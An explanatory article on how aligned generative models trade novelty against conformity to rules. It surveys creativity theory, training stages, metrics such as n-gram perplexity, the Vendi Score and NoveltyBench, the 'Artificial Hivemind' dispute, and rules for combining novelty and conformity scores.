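# Balancing novelty against conformity to rules in aligned generative systems

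## Novelty, rules and usefulness

A generative system is a program that produces text, images, designs or other artefacts on request. The best-known examples are large language models, which write by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Once a model has learned to predict, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The result is called an aligned model. Someone who asks an aligned model for a poem or a candidate drug wants the output to follow the rules of its field, and usually also wants it to be new.

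Novelty and conformity can conflict. Conformity is how closely an output follows the rules and conventions of its domain or of the request. Novelty is how far the output differs from a stated reference set, such as the text the model learned from. Alignment training affects both, often without anyone choosing the balance between them. Much of the vocabulary for discussing that balance comes from psychology, where researchers have argued since the 1950s about what makes work creative.

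### The standard definition

Most psychologists who define creativity use two criteria. In 1953, Morris Stein defined a creative work as a novel one "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group" at some point in time (quoted in Warne, Golightly and Black, 2022, *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*). In 2012, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger credited Stein with the first clear scholarly statement of the idea and shortened it to "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." *Intelligence and Creativity* gives their sentence as the standard definition.

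The novelty criterion excludes a convincing forgery of the Mona Lisa, which may take great skill, as Warne and colleagues observe, but produces nothing new. A meaningless string of letters may be entirely new, but it is excluded by the usefulness criterion because it is worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces this second point to Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

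The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird attack the value criterion with the example of an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. The device is no good for anything, even its maker's purpose, but they hold that it may still be creative. Berys Gaut's milder version of the criterion requires a creative thing to be good of its kind, whether or not the kind is good. This version suits generative systems well because a request normally names a kind, such as a sonnet, and the user wants something good of that kind.

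Other writers would add criteria. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that patent law requires an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field. Runco argued in 2023 that AI made it necessary to update the standard definition, and favoured adding authenticity and intentionality, which Runco finds in human work but not in a machine's. Those two additions concern the maker, so someone who needs a workable floor plan can leave them aside and ask only whether the plan is new and works.

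### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguished three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", Boden's term for an accepted style of thinking and the rules that generate everything in it. Schools of painting and English grammar are both examples. Dickens explored English grammar when he put six adjectives before "old sinner" to describe Scrooge. The phrase is unexpected but grammatical, because English allows any number of adjectives before a noun.

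Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define the space, whereas combination and exploration can produce any amount of novelty without changing the rules. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in its home key. Friedrich Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists took organic molecules to be open strings. It also matters which rule Kekulé changed. He gave up a habitual assumption about the shape of molecules but kept carbon's valence of four, the fact that each carbon atom forms four bonds.

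Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, since even a trivial rule change makes something possible that was impossible before. She advises counting small tweaks as exploration. She also thinks that the vast majority of what original artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time on it. If she is right, keeping to the rules reduces novelty less than one might suppose.

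Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three for a computer, because telling an apt combination from a pointless one takes an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge. Language models now have such a stock, so her expectation is out of date. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025, updated 2026), Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues gave 35 models pairs of unrelated things and asked for links between them and for new concepts built on those links. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model matched the whale's barnacles to the mattress's dust mites and turned the vacuum cleaner into a whale-grooming drone. The 75 people who tried the same tasks scored below nearly every model. Yet one in five of the concepts that models invented for a given item reused properties that another model had invented, so an idea that looks new by itself can look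 much less so beside other models' answers.

### Hard rules, conventions and the purpose of a request

Boden's word "rule" covers very different kinds of requirements. Suppose someone asks a model for a sonnet. Having fourteen lines is a hard rule, a requirement whose breach makes the output worthless or invalid. A theme of love is a convention, a customary way of doing something that a good output may break, as John Donne did when he addressed sonnets to God and to death. The purpose is what the person wants the poem for, such as moving a reader. A program can check the hard rule by counting lines, but there is no such simple check for the purpose, and a model can write fourteen lines about love that don't move anyone.

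Whether a requirement should be treated as a hard rule or a convention depends partly on the request. George Meredith published a sequence of sixteen-line poems that critics commonly treat as sonnets, so for a poet who wants to stretch the form, even the line count is closer to a convention. For a competition that disqualifies anything but fourteen lines, it is a hard rule. Other rules hold whatever the request, such as the valence of carbon or the requirement that each step in a proof be valid. Treating a convention as a hard rule makes a system's work duller than it has to be, while the reverse mistake produces errors such as molecules that cannot exist.

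The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins built a similar separation into a formal version of Boden's theory. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) describes a creative system in this version as having three sets of rules, which define what belongs to the space, generate candidates, and select the valuable ones. For the sonnet, these are the definition of the form, the model's way of writing, and the judgement of whether the poem moves anyone. A developer can change how the model writes without changing the definition of a sonnet.

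### New compared with what?

Espírito Santo and colleagues also give the simplest formal definition of novelty. Let *I* be the inspiring set, everything the maker has encountered so far. An artefact *a* is novel if it is not in that set (*a* ∉ *I*). Whether a poem is novel therefore can't be determined until someone specifies whose experience *I* records. The definition is crude, since moving a comma makes an old poem novel, and practical measures replace the yes-or-no test with a distance.

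The same paper calls an artefact *a* transformative if adding it to a learner's sequence of experiences σ changes the rules the learner infers. Formally, *M*(σ) ≠ *M*(σ ⋄ *a*), where *M*(σ) is the rules inferred from σ, and σ ⋄ *a* is σ with *a* added at the end. Novelty and transformativeness do not imply each other. A learner that always infers the same rules will not change them however many new poems it encounters, while a learner that infers different rules after every experience will change them even when it encounters an old poem again. The proofs use deliberately simple learners, but it holds more generally that many novel outputs are no evidence that any rule has changed.

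A generative system's output can be novel relative to at least four reference sets: what the user has seen, the training data, the model's other answers, and everything that exists in the world. Suppose the sonnet compares two parted lovers to the legs of a pair of compasses. A user who has never read Donne may find the image startling, though Donne used it four centuries ago and the training data almost certainly contain his poem. Now suppose the model instead compares the lovers to two halves of a torn bus ticket, an image no earlier poet has used. If it offers this image to everyone who asks, the hundredth user gets much the same poem as the first. The poems then lack diversity, which is how much a set of outputs to the same request differ from one another. Measuring diversity therefore requires comparing several poems.

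Boden defines the two ends of this range. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who had it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Newton's calculus was psychologically creative whether or not Leibniz developed it first. Historical creativity is usually what matters for a drug or a theorem, but it can never be fully confirmed because, as Warne and colleagues note, showing that something has never existed means proving a negative.

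Researchers who run experiments therefore tend to pick a narrower comparison. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, ask "novel to whom?" and choose the model itself, comparing its new responses with a record of its previous behaviour. They consider historical novelty nearly impossible to validate outside a few areas, such as open conjectures in mathematics, where anyone can verify a solution. Their choice is reasonable for an experiment, but a magazine editor reading the sonnet would make a different comparison.

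### How an aligned model is made

An aligned model is trained in several stages, and any of them can introduce a preference for the usual or the unusual. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training process.

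Pretraining comes first. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), learning to predict each token from those before it. Such a model assigns a text of *T* tokens the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

and training adjusts the model so that the texts in its data become as probable as possible. The outcome is a base model. The fourteen lines and the theme of love enter it in the same way, as regularities in the sonnets it trained on, and nothing in the objective marks one as a rule and the other as a habit. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that a model sampling from these probabilities keeps to the patterns it has learned unless later fine-tuning pushes it away from them.

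The choice of text also matters. The Olmo team removed duplicates, which reduces the weight of passages that were copied often, and gave extra weight to documents that rated highly for quality. If a quality rating favours tidy expository prose, eccentric writing will count for less. A midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens then strengthened the model's mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this stage, so even the base model has had some exposure to how an assistant writes.

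In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains to imitate example answers. If every sonnet among the examples is a love poem, the model becomes more likely to follow that convention. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which includes tests on the earlier OLMo 2, starts from the hypothesis that SFT narrows a model towards the style of a helpful assistant. Developers can work against this by including more authors and stranger poems. But imitation has a built-in limit, which Albalak and colleagues call the creative paradox: training on past creative successes makes a model more likely to repeat them, and they are no longer new when repeated.

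Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Some developers apply reinforcement learning, while Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). The objective typically includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model diverges from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. Human raters tend to choose the more familiar text when two answers are equally good. Researchers call this typicality bias, and a model can learn it from the raters' choices.

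Often no human chooses the preferred answer in a training pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Olmo team made 125,000 of its pairs by having a model with 32 billion parameters write the preferred answer and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion write the rejected one. Preferring the larger model's answer is probably a fair guide to competence, but it doesn't take novelty into account. Developers who want novelty can build pairs in which the rarer of two good answers is preferred, and several research groups have done so.

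The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces answers, a verifier (a program or procedure that checks whether an output meets a hard rule) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A verifier for sonnets could count the lines and perhaps test the rhymes. Unless developers add another judge, the reward does not reflect whether a sonnet moves a reader, and a sonnet identical to the previous thousand scores as high as the first. But a line counter does not penalise strangeness either, so a sonnet about a tax audit passes as easily as one about love, provided the earlier stages have left the model reasonably likely to write it.

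*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through the same sequence of post-training stages and found that the stage with the steepest loss of diversity depended on the training data.

### Two opposite failures

A model can fail by producing something new but useless, such as a "sonnet" of random syllables that resembles no earlier poem. It can also produce something correct but redundant, such as fourteen rhymed lines on love and roses that add nothing to the thousands already in print. Albalak and colleagues do not call either kind of output creative.

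*The Creative Frontier of Generative AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2023) was an early attempt to connect these failures to the known faults of chatbots. It likens too much novelty to hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods with confidence, and too much usefulness to memorisation, in which a model reproduces its training data. In one hypothetical example, a model writing about underwater cities describes a corrosion-resistant building material that does not exist. In another, a model asked for an original story opens with the first words of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

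The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. The likeness is only partial. When a chatbot invents a court case, the citation is false but not very novel, because it usually looks just like a real one. The poem about roses can be redundant even if it shares no line with anything in the training data. Reciting memorised text is also the right response when the user asks for the words of a Shakespeare sonnet.

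The standard definition of creativity makes novelty and usefulness separate requirements, but Mukherjee and Chang mostly treat them as two ends of one scale, so that a model goes wrong by leaning too far towards either. A work can fail both requirements, as a thirteen-line sonnet about roses does, or meet both, as Donne's comparison of lovers to a pair of compasses did. How much novelty a model must give up to be more useful, or the reverse, will vary with the task, and finding out requires measuring each.

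## How novelty is measured

Some measures of novelty compare a single text with the most similar texts in a corpus, a large collection of existing writing. Others compare a batch of answers with one another, so they measure diversity even when they are called novelty measures. A model can score well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Counting shared phrases

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The simplest n-gram measure of novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the corpus. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, used a finer version. For each word in an expression, their program finds the longest run of words leading up to it that also occurs in the corpus. It then works out how often the corpus continues that run with the same word:

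P(word | preceding words) = count(run followed by the word) / count(run).

The program combines these probabilities into a perplexity, which is one divided by their geometric mean. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, and less probable wording has a higher perplexity.

Word matching ignores meaning, so a sonnet that restated Donne's comparison of lovers to compasses in different words would score as new, and random syllables would score higher still. To see how much this matters in practice, Saakyan and colleagues had 26 professional writers closely read passages of about 400 words. In the main study, half the passages were fiction from the *New Yorker* and half came from OLMo and OLMo-2, the open predecessors of Olmo 3. A small follow-up added GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, fitted its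 context and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The two studies produced 8,618 annotations.

N-gram novelty was somewhat informative, since the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of (log) perplexity. But writers judged only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative. A low rate is partly to be expected, because only about 7% of annotations marked an expression as original. Even so, 9% is not much better than picking expressions at random.

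The measure also misses good writing made of common words. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer admired for showing a narrator's emotional distance from his partner. In contrast, GPT-5 used very rare wording when it described someone whispering blessings in a way "that embarrassed the chairs", but the writer who read it thought it did not fit the passage.

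In passages written by the OLMo models, expressions with rarer wording were less likely to fit their context. Human passages showed no such relation. Rewarding one of these models for n-gram novelty alone would therefore risk making its writing less coherent.

### Distance from the training text

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place similar texts close together. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the nearest document *d* in the training corpus *C*:

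novelty(*y*) = min over *d* in *C* of [1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))],

where φ is the embedding function. Taking the minimum means that one close match anywhere in the corpus is enough to make a text unoriginal. Under this definition, a good paraphrase of Donne should no longer pass as new.

One study measured the novelty of outputs from SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. For each output, it retrieved the 100 most similar passages from the training corpus and compared them with the output more finely, in chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. It then divided the similarity by the typical similarity for a reference set, usually text written by people. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as the reference text is, and a lower score means it is more novel.

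Instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models, which are trained to follow requests, produced answers further from their pretraining text than the base models did on mathematics problems, factual questions and rewriting tasks. Nonsense would also be far from that text, so Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers or, in the rewriting task, answers that overlapped sufficiently with a reference. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger base model replied that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, much closer to the corpus than the reference answer was. The tuned model warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51.

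The scoring counted both replies as correct, but the reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system, so some of the tuned model's novelty looks like a change to worse content. The larger base model solved 394 mathematics problems and its tuned version solved 649, so their scores do not cover the same problems.

The result is compatible with the many findings that tuning narrows a model's output, because answers can be far from the corpus but close to each other. Suppose texts are points on a line, with corpus documents at 0, 10 and 20. A base model gives answers at 1, 9 and 21. Each is 1 away from the nearest document, and the answers are on average about 13 apart. A tuned model gives answers at 14, 15 and 16. These are on average more than 4 away from the nearest document, but only about 1.3 from each other. Tuning has made the answers more novel and much less diverse.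 This could happen if a model adopted a helpful, advice-giving manner that is uncommon on the web and then used it every time. Davydov and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches a model to answer in more diverse ways, but their score can't establish that because it compares answers only with the corpus.

Other embedding-based scores use "novelty" to mean something else. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) calculate the average distance between the words in a response and compare it with the same average for a set of good responses to the same prompt. Their novelty score is the absolute difference between the two. A response whose words are unusually alike can therefore score as high as one whose words are unusually far apart.

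### The effective number of answers

The obvious way to measure the diversity of a batch of answers is to average the distance between every pair. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes an alternative based on how ecologists count species. If a forest contains a hundred species but nearly every tree is an oak, its *effective* number of species is close to one.

The calculation starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* answers, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. The Vendi Score is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

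VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to *n*, the number of answers, when no two have anything in common. If the answers fall into groups, with identical answers within each group and nothing in common between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the batch.

Suppose two models each write ten metaphors for time. Model A compares time to a river five times and to a weaver five times. Model B compares it to a river seven times, and once each to a thief, a candle and a glacier. Two metaphors have similarity 1 if they use the same image and 0 otherwise.

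| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Different images | 2 | 4 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Vendi Score | 2.00 | 2.56 |

Model A is more diverse by average distance, because 25 of its 45 pairs differ, compared with 24 of model B's. Model B is clearly more diverse by the Vendi Score. The average distance in this example is the chance that two answers picked at random will differ, so it depends mostly on the large groups. The Vendi Score is based on entropy, which gives more weight to rare answers. Model A is therefore slightly better for someone who will read only two metaphors, and model B is better for someone who will read all ten.

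Friedman and Dieng also object that average distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. When a large batch goes from two equal groups to four and then to eight, the Vendi Score doubles each time, while the average distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

The Vendi Score needs no reference corpus, but the user must choose a similarity function, and that choice can change the result. The score also does not measure quality, so ten unrelated strings of gibberish could score close to the maximum. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using it alongside a measure of quality. Computing the score can be slow for large batches. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the general computation takes on the order of *n*²*d* + *n*³ steps for *n* texts with embeddings of length *d*. When *d* is much smaller than *n*, a shortcut reduces this to about *d*²*n*.

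### Answers a user would want to see

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent under this definition, though an n-gram measure would find differences between them.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that should draw varied answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". Of these, 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times. A classifier compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every group so far. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none do. The number of groups after *k* answers is called distinct_k.

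A second score brings in quality. It imagines a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability *p*, set at 0.8. An answer equivalent to an earlier one is worth nothing to this user. A new one is worth its quality *uᵢ*, on a scale of 1 to 10:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ,

where newᵢ is 1 if answer *i* starts a new group and 0 if it does not. Ten copies of a perfect answer get 2.24 out of 10. A second perfect answer adds 1.79 if it comes straight after the first, but only 0.30 if it comes last, because most users would have left by then.

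The number of distinct answers and the utility score can rank models in opposite orders. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave an average of 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 3.20 for Llama 3.1 405B. But the small model's answers were worse, and its utility score was 2.81, compared with 3.39. Among the other systems in this early-2025 test, all since superseded, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76.

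These numbers depend on two other models, a classifier and a reward model. The classifier matched human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs, and the researchers supplied those labels themselves. With an error rate of about one in five, small differences between models are unreliable. The quality scores come from the reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. If it has learned people's preference for familiar text, utility scores will be too low for the unusual answers that the benchmark is meant to credit.

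### Judgement by a language model

A more direct method is to give a language model instructions for judging how original a text is. Unlike n-gram counts, this method can in principle detect paraphrases and phrases that make no sense in context. When Saakyan and colleagues tested models on their writers' annotations, frontier models did much better than chance but had particular trouble spotting expressions that didn't fit the passage. On a separate dataset, a model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences better than an n-gram measure did.

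Automated judges seem to be least reliable where people's tastes differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and model judges. Agreement was substantially lower for responses of similar quality and for responses that divided the human raters. Part of this drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when the items compared are about equally good. But a judge of creative work is most needed in these cases, since several different answers may be equally worth having.

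Using a model to judge novelty can also be circular, because the judge may miss habits it shares with the model it is judging. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that model judges prefer text resembling their own and that their ratings shift with the wording of the instructions.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

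Jiang and colleagues mainly studied whether language models all give the same answers. They assembled 26,000 open-ended queries from real users and reported that individual models repeated themselves and that different models produced strikingly similar responses. They called this the Artificial Hivemind and warned that it could make human thought more uniform over time.

Their best-known example came from asking 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They embedded the responses, plotted them in two dimensions and reported just two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Cosine similarity provided more general evidence. Even with a sampling method intended to increase diversity, 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs of responses to different prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

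Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined this evidence in September 2026. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had a language model label the image in each one instead of relying on embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than the sculptor or the pickpocket, and many other images were less common still. They also obtained 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and found that 90.2% of them used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The flat plot was probably misleading, since two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation in the new data.

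This correction is not very reassuring about diversity. Much of the long tail came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that committed to one, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and the effective number of images fell from 6.23 to 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the concentration, but they argue that its shape matters because the alternatives already appear under an ordinary prompt, so a better prompt might bring them out.

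Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. Of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it was the least diverse by the average similarity of each model's responses, but among the most diverse by effective rank. Effective rank is closely related to the Vendi Score and estimates how many directions the embeddings spread in. The responses stayed close to the river metaphor but differed in many small ways, so the choice of measure changed the ranking, as it did for models A and B.

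Schaeffer and colleagues' more general objection concerns the 0.8 threshold. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more alike than answers to unrelated prompts even if their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas in two ways, by having a language model label them and by clustering the embeddings.

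| Pairs compared | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61.2% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by clustering | 61% | 32% |

Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them passed the threshold meant to indicate convergence. This affects other measures built on embeddings too. If ten answers expressed ten different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi Score would be about 3.2.

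Part of the original finding still holds. Pairs of responses to the same prompt score above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the models repeat ideas more than the shared prompt alone explains. The true excess could be somewhat larger, because models also wrote the comparison pairs, and a shared style may have made them more similar.

Nobody knows how people would compare, because no one has collected a matched set of human answers. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so a crowd of people might use it heavily too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who wrote eight human answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. Even though the eight writers all worked or studied at one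 institution, their answers were more diverse than those of most models. The models of the time were therefore probably less varied than people, but this does not show whether the same is true for the hivemind prompts or for newer models.

The last disagreement was over remedies. Because the diversity-oriented sampling method had made little difference, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one method shows little about others, and tried rewording the prompt. Telling models to act as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the effective rank of the pooled responses, a measure of their spread in the embedding space, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas, counted by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

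Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now refer to "two primary visual clusters" and acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify and that embeddings may not capture all creative variation.

### Do semantic-distance tests predict creative work?

Psychologists use quick tests based on the distance between meanings. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a person names ten nouns that are as different as possible, and the score is the average distance between the nouns' embeddings. Researchers have given such tests to language models, and some have concluded that the models are more creative than people, others that they are less so.

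Evidence that the Divergent Association Task (DAT) measures creativity is modest even for humans. DAT scores correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with scores for thinking up unusual uses for objects, which correlate at only about 0.2 with creative achievement. The test is also easy for machines to game. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that picks distant words one after another. It scored 94.1, while humans averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1.

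They then gave four tests to 55 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with the models' scores on benchmarks of actual creative work. The tests were the DAT, a version of it that requires the words to be relevant to a cue, a test of free association in chains, and the Remote Associates Test, which asks for the one word that links three others ("cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake"). Because strong models tend to do well at everything, the researchers also measured general ability with a standard knowledge and reasoning exam, and calculated how well each test predicted the part of a benchmark score that general ability did not explain.

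The DAT predicted creative writing best. Its correlations with three writing benchmarks were 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61, and they remained significant at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68 after adjustment for general ability. The Remote Associates Test had correlations of 0.44 to 0.62, but these were no longer significant after the adjustment, so it seems mostly to measure general ability. No test predicted scientific ideation after the adjustment, though a comparison of 20 to 22 models could have missed a small relationship. Two of the three writing benchmarks rely on language models as judges, so the DAT's correlations with those two partly reflect how language models score writing.

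No test significantly predicted the diversity of a model's answers. The DAT's correlation with NoveltyBench utility was only 0.06, apparently because a model's lists were much alike even though each contained words far apart in meaning. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

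## How novelty and conformity scores are combined

The Divergent Association Task measures only how far apart in meaning the words in a list are, so a random list can score as high as an inventive one. A system choosing between a safe poem and a strange one also needs a conformity score and a rule for choosing based on both scores. The four common rules are a weighted sum, a product, a gate and a Pareto front, and they can lead to different choices from the same scores.

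### Four rules and five sonnets

Suppose a model is asked for five sonnets, and a program scores each from 0 to 1 for novelty and for conformity. A is a correct fourteen-line sonnet about roses. B also keeps the form, and it compares two parted lovers to a torn bus ticket. C has sixteen lines and a stranger image than B's. D is random syllables, and E is a clumsy thirteen-line poem about roses.

| Sonnet | Novelty | Conformity | Equal-weight sum | Product |
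|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

A weighted sum is *w* × novelty + (1 − *w*) × conformity, where *w* is between 0 and 1. As *w* rises from 0, the winner changes from A to B at 0.25, to C at about 0.43 and to D at about 0.86, so C wins when the weights are equal. D, which is random syllables, can win because a sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a zero on the other.

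C also scores highest when the two measures are multiplied, but D can never win because a zero on either measure makes the product zero. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) used this kind of rule to define a creative outcome as utility multiplied by learning. They also call the result "implausible utility" because learning in their account depends mostly on surprise.

A gate discards everything below a minimum conformity score and selects the most novel of what remains. A gate at 0.8 selects B, and a gate at 1.0 selects A. Both reject C, which scores 0.6, just as they reject D, which scores zero. This is right if the poem is for a competition that disqualifies anything but fourteen lines. Some automated research systems apply the gate to novelty instead, discarding ideas too close to published work.

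The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without losing on the other. Only E falls off it, because B is both more novel and more correct. D stays on, since nothing is more novel than random syllables. The front therefore leaves four sonnets, and a person has to choose between them. (Quality-diversity algorithms avoid a single choice by keeping an archive of good solutions of different kinds.)

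The rules also depend on different properties of the scores. A sum depends on the units. If every novelty score is halved, the equal-weight sum picks B instead of C, while the product still picks C. A product depends on where zero lies. If both scales ran from 1 to 2, the random syllables would score 2.0 against 3.04 for C, so the product would reject them much less decisively. The Pareto front needs only the rankings on each measure. This matters because novelty has no natural unit, so "equal weights" on a perplexity and a conformity score mean very little.

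A weighted sum can also make a reasonable option impossible to choose. If we add a sonnet F that scores 0.6 for novelty and 0.8 for conformity, it is on the Pareto front, and a gate at 0.8 ranks it above B. But B has a higher weighted sum than F whenever *w* is below 0.5, and C does whenever *w* is above 0.4, so no value of *w* selects F.

The scores alone don't determine which rule is right. The competition entrant should want A, and a magazine editor might want C. A developer who picks equal weights because they look neutral is still making a value judgment about how much correctness a given amount of novelty is worth.

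One way to narrow the choice of formula is to set requirements in advance. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) proposes eight such postulates. One is that an object counts as creative only if it has all three attributes the formula measures, which is a reason not to use a plain sum. Another is that the score must change continuously, which is a reason not to use a gate, where a tiny drop in conformity can reduce a top-ranked poem's score to zero. A product can satisfy both. But continuity is a questionable requirement when the rules are hard, since a sonnet competition does not give partial credit for a poem with fifteen lines.

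### A gate in practice: the Conditional Divergent Association Task

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) showed how badly a test can go wrong without a conformity score. They gave the DAT to a range of leading models and compared them with two baselines that they consider uncreative. The first drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large lexical database. When they scored the answers with an embedding model less sensitive to rare words than the usual one, no model family beat the random nouns at any sampling temperature they tried. Random nouns score well because they are usually unrelated to each other.

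In the second baseline, the same models were told to maximise their DAT score, and most model families scored higher than with the ordinary instructions. This comparison is less informative because the ordinary instructions are also to give words that are as different as possible, but it does suggest that a model's score depends partly on whether it recognises the test.

Their replacement, the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT), gives the model a cue noun and asks for ten nouns that are very different from each other but all associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Novelty is the average distance between the words, as in the DAT, and appropriateness is their average similarity to the cue. A model passes the gate if its appropriateness across the 539 cues is significantly higher than that of random nouns,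 and its final score is its novelty alone.

Every model passed the gate at every temperature, so the ranking depended only on novelty. The threshold was low, comparable to one set just high enough to exclude D in the sonnet example. It also applied to a model's average, so a model could pass even if some of its lists did not follow the cue.

Families of smaller models designed for speed generally scored higher for novelty, while families of larger, more advanced models produced more appropriate words. Both kinds appeared on the Pareto front, and no family was best on both measures. A stricter gate would have excluded the smaller models first, so the finding that they are more creative depends on where Nakajima and colleagues set it. In a small comparison with 99 human word lists, the smaller models came closer to human levels of novelty, and many advanced models stayed closer to the cue than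 people did.

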